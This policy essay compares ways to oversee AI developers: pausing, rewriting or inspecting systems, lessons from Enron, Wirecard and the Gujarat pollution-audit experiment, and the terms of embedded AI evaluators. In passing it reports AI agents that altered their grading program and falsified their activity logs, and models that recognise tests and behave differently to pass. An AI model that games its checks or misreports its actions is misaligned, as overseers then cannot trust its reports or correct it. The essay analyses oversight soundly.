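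An overseer's milder measures work only if companies believe it might use stronger ones. Switzerland's financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. To be believed, an AI overseer would need to pause something occasionally. It could begin with a narrow use, such as a chatbot's deployment in hospitals, and leave the product available elsewhere.

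Some faults would still go uncorrected. If the company refuses to correct the dose and the error is too minor to justify a pause, the overseer can only publish its finding and hope that doctors, journalists or courts act on it, whereas an overseer that could rewrite outputs would fix the dose itself.

### People who depend on the system

Pausing an AI system can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital uses AI to check prescriptions, and it misses one dangerous drug combination in a hundred. If the staff would miss three in a hundred without it, pausing it makes patients less safe. Rewriting its outputs would often do less harm, because the service could continue.

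A halt does the least harm when the overseer acts early, since nobody depends on a model that a company hasn't released. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a short list of things a supervisor may halt, starting with large training runs, and all of them come fairly early. Sahoo and colleagues make a similar point about the committees that approve medical research, which review a study before it recruits patients, when stopping it is least disruptive.

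When a system is already in use, its developer can usually make the same repair that the overseer would have made, as xAI did when it reversed the Grok edit. So an overseer could report the fault, set a short deadline, and pause the system only if the company missed it, or immediately if the danger was too great to wait. This approach is harder to defend when a company cannot or will not make the repair, perhaps because it has gone bankrupt. Its users would lose the service, which an overseer with the power to rewrite might have saved.

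### Correcting a misaligned model

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Switching it off leaves it misaligned, so someone has to correct it before anyone can safely switch it on again. Whoever corrects it seems to need the power to rewrite.

Someone must be able to correct an AI model, but it need not be the overseer. Anthropic's constitution, the published rules for its Claude models, forbids them to resist being shut down, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct, open for public comment until late October 2026, covers correction as well as shutdown. A model that followed either rule would let its developer switch it off when an overseer ordered a pause, and one that followed Microsoft's would also accept retraining by its developer. The overseer would not need to write any of the correction.

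A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the agents in OpenAI's July tests altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. They recommend that the system watching an agent, and never the agent itself, keep the record of the agent's actions. An overseer would need such records to tell whether a correction had worked.

The overseer would also need to watch the people making the corrections. A model that never resists correction will accept bad corrections too, and the model handled the Grok edit like any other instruction. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the companies' rules are right for the machine, but ask who holds the switch and who decides to use it.

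A developer that keeps the power to correct its models therefore needs someone to inspect the corrections, including changes to prompts and training, and to pause the model if a correction makes it worse. Microsoft's draft helps a little, because it also forbids models to hide their reasoning from human auditors. But this arrangement does more to limit a bad developer than to improve it. If the developer keeps producing misaligned models, the overseer can keep them switched off, but the company still won't have produced a good one.

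### Why inspection alone is not enough

Sahoo and colleagues argue that giving an overseer only the power to inspect would be worse than it looks, even if it avoids the dangers of a power to rewrite and the drawbacks of a power to pause. They write about military uses of AI research, where they think universities and companies produce ethics statements and impact assessments that change nothing. They call this laundering, because people treat having considered a harm as having dealt with it. They propose a veto over the transfer and deployment of research, with triggers fixed in advance and a right of appeal.

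They support this with a toy model. Each institution chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1, and its payoff is

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

where r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors. The first term is the advantage from military work, which is larger when rivals hold back. The second is the reputation for being ethical, and the third is the cost of restraint. With the default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), everyone settles at r = γ/(2κ + β) = 0.15.

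The share of harm prevented is D × ρ × r, where D is the amount of ethics review and ρ is the enforceable share of responsibility from the formula above. With full review (D = 1), six parties and no veto, the share is 1 × 0.13 × 0.15, or about 2%, so harm falls from 100 to 98. With a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set ρ to 1 and r to whatever level the veto enforces. If that level is 0.9, harm falls to 10.

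This strong result for the veto assumes that it works. Setting ρ to 1 means the veto holder always has full authority and everyone obeys. If ρ were only 0.5, perhaps because companies evaded half the orders, harm would be 55. If the veto holder served the companies and enforced only the restraint they would have chosen anyway, harm would be 85 even with perfect obedience. Sahoo and colleagues admit elsewhere in the paper that hostile interests could capture a veto, but they leave this out of the toy model.

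The model has a useful implication that the paper doesn't stress. Because the three terms are multiplied together, an overseer that can stop a system but never reviews its inner workings (D = 0) prevents no harm in the model, and neither does one that sees everything but has no power to stop the system.

Sahoo and colleagues' comparison with medical research is better evidence than the model, because American research ethics committees have the legal power to block studies. They credit these committees with making abuses like the Tuskegee study rare. From 1932 to 1972, government doctors in that study left black men with syphilis untreated, even after penicillin became available. But the committees arrived along with new federal rules and the threat of losing research funds, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the veto. Some committees also lack money and expertise,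 and some end up serving the institutions whose research they review.

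## Audit institutions: the power to inspect and report

Auditors can usually inspect and report but cannot stop or rewrite anything, and they have long worked under these limits. State auditors examine how governments spend public money. Company auditors are private accounting firms that check the accounts companies publish for investors.

National audit offices set out their principles in the *Lima Declaration* (1977) of INTOSAI, their international association. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) deals with keeping a supreme audit institution (SAI), a country's top public auditor, free from interference. These principles describe an ideal, and INTOSAI admitted in 2007 that no audit office met all of them.

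### How an audit works

An audit compares the facts to a standard, without which an auditor could only give an opinion. Auditors check a company against a set of accounting rules. They check a ministry against the law and the budget, and often also assess whether the spending achieved results.

The auditor then needs evidence. Under INTOSAI's Lima Declaration, a state auditor may see every record of financial management and require any other information she considers necessary to be provided by a deadline. Company auditors have similar rights to information from the company they audit, but they generally can't force its bank or customers to answer them.

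Auditors can't check every payment, so they take a sample. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, once tried to check nearly everything. In 1945 it had more than 14,000 staff and a backlog of about 35 million payment vouchers. It later handed routine checking back to the departments.

If a fraction p of payments is wrong, a random sample of n payments misses every error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When one payment in a hundred is wrong, a sample of 299 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one error, but the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000 when one in ten thousand is wrong. Because random sampling is much better at finding common errors than rare ones, auditors also deliberately pick out the largest and strangest items. The same arithmetic applies to testing a chatbot for rare but dangerous answers.

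The auditor then gives an opinion, which for company accounts takes one of a few fixed forms. A clean opinion means the accounts give a fair picture in all important respects. A qualified opinion means they do so apart from a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they don't. An auditor who could not get enough evidence issues a disclaimer, meaning she has no opinion. Even a clean opinion offers only "reasonable assurance", and investors often take it for more.

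INTOSAI, the international organization of national audit institutions, wants these institutions to report to parliament at least once a year, to publish the report, and to decide for themselves what goes into it. The audited body should then have to comment within a set time and say what it has done about the findings. In the United States, the head of a federal agency must tell Congress in writing how the agency has acted on recommendations from the Government Accountability Office.

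The GAO can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, yet by its own count agencies carry out between 70% and 80% of them within four years. The GAO reports to Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets, and this gives agencies a reason to comply. The rate may also be high partly because the GAO recommends things that agencies will accept.

### Keeping auditors out of management

The Mexico Declaration bars state auditors from taking any part, or appearing to take part, in managing the bodies they audit. Unless a law requires otherwise, they examine how a government carries out its policy, not the policy itself. Under the Lima Declaration, the government remains "fully and solely responsible for its acts and omissions" and can't excuse itself by pointing to an audit.

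INTOSAI, the international organization of state audit institutions, accepts that checking spending before it happens, or "pre-audit", can prevent damage that a later audit could only record. But pre-audit also creates too much work and blurs responsibility, since the official who spent the money can say that the auditor raised no objection. INTOSAI leaves each country to decide whether to use pre-audit, but treats audit after the event as indispensable. An overseer who can halt an AI release can also prevent damage, but responsibility would be blurred in the same way if the developer could treat the overseer's silence as approval.

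Accountants call the danger of judging one's own work the self-review threat. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore forbids an accounting firm from selling certain other services to a listed company it audits, including bookkeeping, designing financial software, valuing assets, running the internal audit and performing management functions. The firm may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee, a group of directors, approves it in advance. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for private AI evaluators, who could not sell advice or repairs to a company they evaluate.

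The US Inspector General Act of 1978 provides for watchdogs within federal agencies, called inspectors general, who can demand documents and who report to the agency's head and to Congress. The Act forbids anyone to transfer "program operating responsibilities" to an inspector general, which keeps inspectors general from running the programs they audit.

An inspector general can still start doing the work of running a programme. In the early 1990s, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays railway workers' pensions, began auditing whether railways paid their payroll taxes. A federal appeals court refused to enforce his demand for documents in 1993, holding that ongoing checks of this kind were a job for the agencies that ran the scheme.

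Congress was less careful with the GAO when it passed a 1985 law requiring the agency's head to work out spending cuts that the president would then have to make. The Supreme Court struck this down a year later in *Bowsher v. Synar* because Congress could remove the head of the GAO, which meant the Constitution did not let him carry out the laws. The ruling was not about auditing, but the arrangement would also have left the government's auditor checking the effects of his own cuts.

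### Enron and Wirecard

Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley ban largely because of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave those accounts clean opinions. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for other work, so it had a lot of income to lose by annoying the client. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s, and was therefore checking systems that its own staff had helped to run.

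Some people at Andersen saw the problem, including Carl Bass, an accounting expert who objected to several of Enron's methods. Andersen's Enron team overruled him, and in early 2001, after Enron complained, the firm took him off Enron matters. Andersen had the access and expertise it needed, but it let Enron influence who used them.

Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded Enron documents when investigators started asking questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the firm. That left four firms to audit most of the world's large companies. Any regulator that wants to close another has to ask who would take over its clients.

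In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in cash, supposedly held in two Philippine banks, probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for about a decade. According to the *Financial Times*, EY went three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Asking the bank is one of the oldest checks in auditing. The newspaper's journalists had far less access than EY, but they had been publishing doubts about Wirecard since 2015.

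It's hard to say how far EY's staff were deceived, careless or reluctant to press a client. A ban on consulting does little about reluctance, because the audit fee is itself a reason to keep the client happy. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) recalls that three former heads of the US stock market regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, and that the idea failed. The four economists knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor, so they created one with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

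### An experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. A court ordered the audits after farmers sued over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019).

The formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm caught cheating could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants in the comparison group paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

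The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the findings.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
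- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19% of the back-check readings, lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks legal without looking suspiciously clean.

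Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' readings for smoke particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

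About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, but capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

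The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. More honest audits led the dirtiest plants to clean up but not most of the others, probably because the regulator was ready to shut down mainly the dirtiest ones. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity. When a plant exceeded ten times the limit, more than 70% were. The threats were real, since about one plant in ten had lost its electricity or water at least once in the year before the experiment.

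The experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began for every auditor in the new system at once, so there was no comparison group. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

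The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long, expensive trial to learn that randomly assigned auditors do better than auditors the firms choose themselves. The blogger added that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. The objection is fair about the direction of the effect, but hardly anyone could have guessed its size. The blogger also granted that the trial gave the regulator the momentum to overcome internal resistance.

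Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees for auditors across the state in 2015. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said the new rules also required double-checking of the auditors' work. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still only scrutinising the reports, and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. That is a serious gap, because a plant can still pay an assigned auditor for a good report. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but changed nothing.

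### Rituals and ignored findings

Even an honest audit has no effect if nobody uses it. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost the case.

Auditors have issued a disclaimer on the US Defense Department's accounts every year, starting with its first department-wide audit in 2018. This means they couldn't give an opinion, because the department can't properly account for much of what it owns. Congress still funds the department, since closing the armed forces over poor accounting isn't a realistic option. The audits have helped in some ways, such as finding spare parts that the Navy had lost track of, but a disclaimer puts little pressure on an organisation that can't lose its funding.

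Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, offers a more general explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors of large organisations can't examine all the work, so they examine the organisation's own controls, checking, for example, whether a procedure exists and whether someone signed the form. The organisation then learns to produce forms, and the audit reassures outsiders while the work continues much as before. Power calls this decoupling. He also noticed that when an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing can do the job. After Enron, Congress required managers to report on their companies' financial controls and auditors to check those reports.

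The Gujarat results are evidence against applying Power's argument to every audit. Auditors there had to measure smoke and waste water, and when they did this more honestly, pollution fell. Confirming that an AI company has a safety policy is much closer to the ritual Power describes than testing the model is.

### How an auditor gains control

Power also describes the opposite outcome, which he calls colonisation. An organisation takes the audit so seriously that it rearranges its work around whatever the auditors check. The auditors then end up directing the organisation, even though they have no authority to give it orders.

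In the 2000s, the government wanted emergency departments in English hospitals to deal with patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients waiting in ambulances outside because the clock started only when they entered the building. Managers could lose their jobs over the figures, so the pressure on hospitals came from the penalties as well as the measurement.

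Something similar could happen with AI without any formal penalty. Suppose an auditor scores chatbots on the same fifty medical questions every year, and hospitals buy only from the companies with the highest scores. Developers will train their chatbots to give the answers the auditor prefers, so the auditor will in effect have written those answers without changing any model itself. Drawing new questions each time would make this harder, much as the unannounced back-checks did in Gujarat, but developers could still learn the auditor's general preferences.

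State auditors can also gain control through a say in the standards they apply. Under the Lima Declaration, a government may adopt accounting rules only after the audit office agrees, which gives the office a veto over those rules. INTOSAI is more cautious about advice. Audit offices may comment on draft laws, but officials alone are responsible for accepting or rejecting the comments, and the advice must not anticipate later audit findings. This is hard to achieve, because an office that recommended a new payroll system will find it awkward to report that the system was a mistake.

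Finally, an auditor's refusal to sign can stop a company if other people's decisions depend on the signature. In June 2020, EY told Wirecard that it could not confirm the €1.9 billion and would not approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard's banks had the right to call in about €2 billion of loans if the company did not publish the accounts by 19 June. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June, although EY had no legal power to close it.

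## Independent evaluators inside and outside AI companies

Independent evaluators check AI companies roughly as auditors check company accounts, but with fewer rights. Banks and investors notice when an auditor refuses to sign a company's accounts, whereas an AI company can release a model without an evaluator's approval. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluations, so what evaluators may see, test and publish depends mostly on their contracts with the companies.

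Most evaluators have worked from outside, testing a model during a short period of early access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, but received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

More testing time would help only up to a point. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are weak evidence of how a model behaves in other settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. An evaluator inside the company can read training records and logs of the model's real work, which are harder for a model to fake.

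### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

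METR has started work at Anthropic. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

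Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. METR is at the top, and other evaluators have weaker terms. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those at the lowest level see less, carry out narrow investigations, and need approval to publish. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio better access and publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient.

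The right to publish was in dispute until shortly before METR's arrangement became public. Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies reasonably fear that evaluators will pass trade secrets to rivals, but the details a company most wants to hide may be the ones that show how risky a model is.

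OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
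- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publicly share results about internal-only models, which would include a model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

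These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, is harsher. Its article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate.

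A larger gap, Thezvi points out, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An evaluator who studies only models would miss a failure like the staff's decision not to act on the June alarm before the Hugging Face break-in.

### The accord, the state laws and the federal bills

OpenAI says its four agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Their pledges include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so it does not legally require them to do this.

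Several states have gone further. The table covers state and federal measures and relies mainly on Kalkar and colleagues. "Frontier" developers are those that build the most advanced models.

| Measure | Status | Main provision on evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Verification organisations must earn a state designation by 2028, but no developer has to use one |
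| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers must undergo a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | The state may choose up to five verification organisations for a pilot |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission studies whether verification organisations would be useful |
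| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Verification organisations could obtain a voluntary licence |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI would license most of the organisations that assess frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Large frontier developers would need an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department |

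Of the laws already passed, only the one in Illinois will require developers to undergo audits, starting in 2028. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since moved up the start dates of both California laws, but they regulate evaluators without requiring developers to use them. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu called in September for a committee vote on the FRONTIER AI Act, Jefferson Public Radio reports. In November, Newsom was still complaining that President Trump leaves regulation to the companies.

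Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that Congress will act in time. He would have the White House tell companies it wants evaluators inside, and telephone them if something goes wrong. He thinks companies would comply, since OpenAI and Anthropic won't want to risk their stock market listings by suing. This would be quick, but the evaluators' access would then depend on what one administration wanted. Leicht himself calls the arrangement objectionable and would prefer a law.

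Kalkar and colleagues instead criticize these measures for concentrating on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. A company might use one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs outside verification. They would tie each finding to a particular version and use, so that a company couldn't cite a clean report on last spring's chatbot as evidence about this autumn's.

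### Who lets the evaluators in

According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), companies give evaluators access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. The paper proposes a single agreement covering several years of funding and access, including access to internal models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. Combining the two makes sense because an evaluator with guaranteed funding but no access would have little to test.

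State evaluators need permission too. Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The British institute also depends on the US government, which blocked its early access until October 2026. A foreign evaluator can therefore be shut out even if the company is willing to let it in.

Evaluators working inside a company need its employees to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

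Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

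OpenAI says that all three fired researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company also says that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific.

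Without those specifics, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping an employment matter private. But the dismissals could harm evaluations even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Employees may hesitate to tell evaluators about faults because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with evaluators and don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong.

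Clear rules about what staff may tell evaluators would help, and so would private interviews, which METR proposed in mid-October. In its June policy framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) proposes banning retaliation against staff who report in good faith to the authorities or other appropriate recipients.

### Who pays

METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in unpaid, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR also planned to pay for its own work at Anthropic. This removes the most obvious reason to please a client, but METR still depends on AI companies in other ways. By its own account, it needs access to unreleased models and uses companies' products without paying for all the computing power. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and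 some of its people have close friends, relatives or other close personal ties at the companies.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In October, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they are invited back, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

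Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, has a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying it directly for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so a damning report could hurt its own sales. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture seems to fail that test, as would Arthur Andersen, which sold consulting services to Enron while auditing it.

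Anthropic says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also favours pooled funding. She told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

If AI companies paid evaluators through a shared pool, an evaluator wouldn't lose a fee by annoying one company. But if contributions were voluntary, the companies could still cut off funding to all the evaluators at once. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies pay for shared testing tools but not fund whoever defines "safe" and "tested".

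### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic warns in its framework of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will ask the least and judge most generously.

Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a particular fault, independently of the others. If the state assigns one at random, the company has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If the company can hire all five and publish only the most favourable report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A company that already knows which evaluator is the most lenient needs to hire only that one.

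To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Newsom similarly recommended that California issue licences to verification organisations, revoke them from those that lack independence or expertise, and consider having state officials assign the work. The state legislature can take up new bills from 7 December.

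Randomly assigning auditors was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, but it doesn't achieve much with only three evaluators who each expect to assess the same company again next year. Many firms can measure factory emissions, while only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI systems, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom. Perhaps two or three of them could do everything METR does.

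If officials pick the evaluator, there is also a risk that the government will always send the harshest one to a company it dislikes and the mildest to a company it favours. A lottery would reduce this risk, provided that the ratings are fair. Even so, Leicht is probably right that capture is a bigger danger while companies can choose whether to be evaluated. He expects evaluators to become more adversarial once a government requires their work.

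### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could also use private evaluators as something close to regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who sat on Newsom's panel, calls her version "regulatory markets". The government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision and has proposed his own version, "private governance", which Fathom turned into model legislation.

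The case for this approach is that legislators and government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up with it. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition among them should push them to improve their methods.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition might then reward the most lenient verifier instead of the best one. In Connecticut's pilot, certification will help a company defend itself in court, so an undeserved certificate could deprive an injured person of compensation. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

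Insurance should work quite well for harms that happen fairly often, such as agents breaking into other companies' computers, but it's less convincing for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a careless insurer has a 90% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without paying a claim. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse.

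The state could answer the essay's objection more directly by assigning verifiers and paying them from a pool. But verifiers would then no longer compete for customers, and that competition is a large part of Hadfield and Ball's case. Verifiers could still compete for good ratings from the state, as Anthropic proposes, but this requires officials who can tell good verification from bad, and the shortage of such officials was one of the reasons for using private verifiers.

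### Evaluators who advise on repairs

An evaluator that finds a fault often has a good idea of how to fix it, and companies want to hear it. But an evaluator that suggests a fix again risks self-review, because it may later have to assess that fix.

Some advice poses little risk to an evaluator's independence. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, to see whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI narrowly limited what they could cover, and METR needed its approval to publish the review. Those restrictions are more worrying than the advice, because suggesting a better test doesn't give METR a stake in whether the model passes it.

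Reporting a security hole privately so that the company can close it is also normal practice. METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents after a pilot review in July and August 2026. OpenAI said it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations had not verified this. Checking the fixes would not have compromised their independence, because OpenAI had made the fixes itself.

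Goodfire's work at OpenAI is much harder to call independent. Goodfire plans to help debug training runs and improve how models behave, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to make changes. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer than another audit would. But Goodfire would be a poor judge of a model it had helped to train, so OpenAI shouldn't count this work among the independent assessments it agreed to in the White House accord.

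Kalkar and colleagues propose banning evaluators from selling repairs. This would address the financial conflict of interest, but an evaluator can be just as attached to advice it gave for free. A better rule would let evaluators describe a fault, show how to reproduce it and state what a repair must achieve. If an evaluator also designs the repair, someone else should test it.

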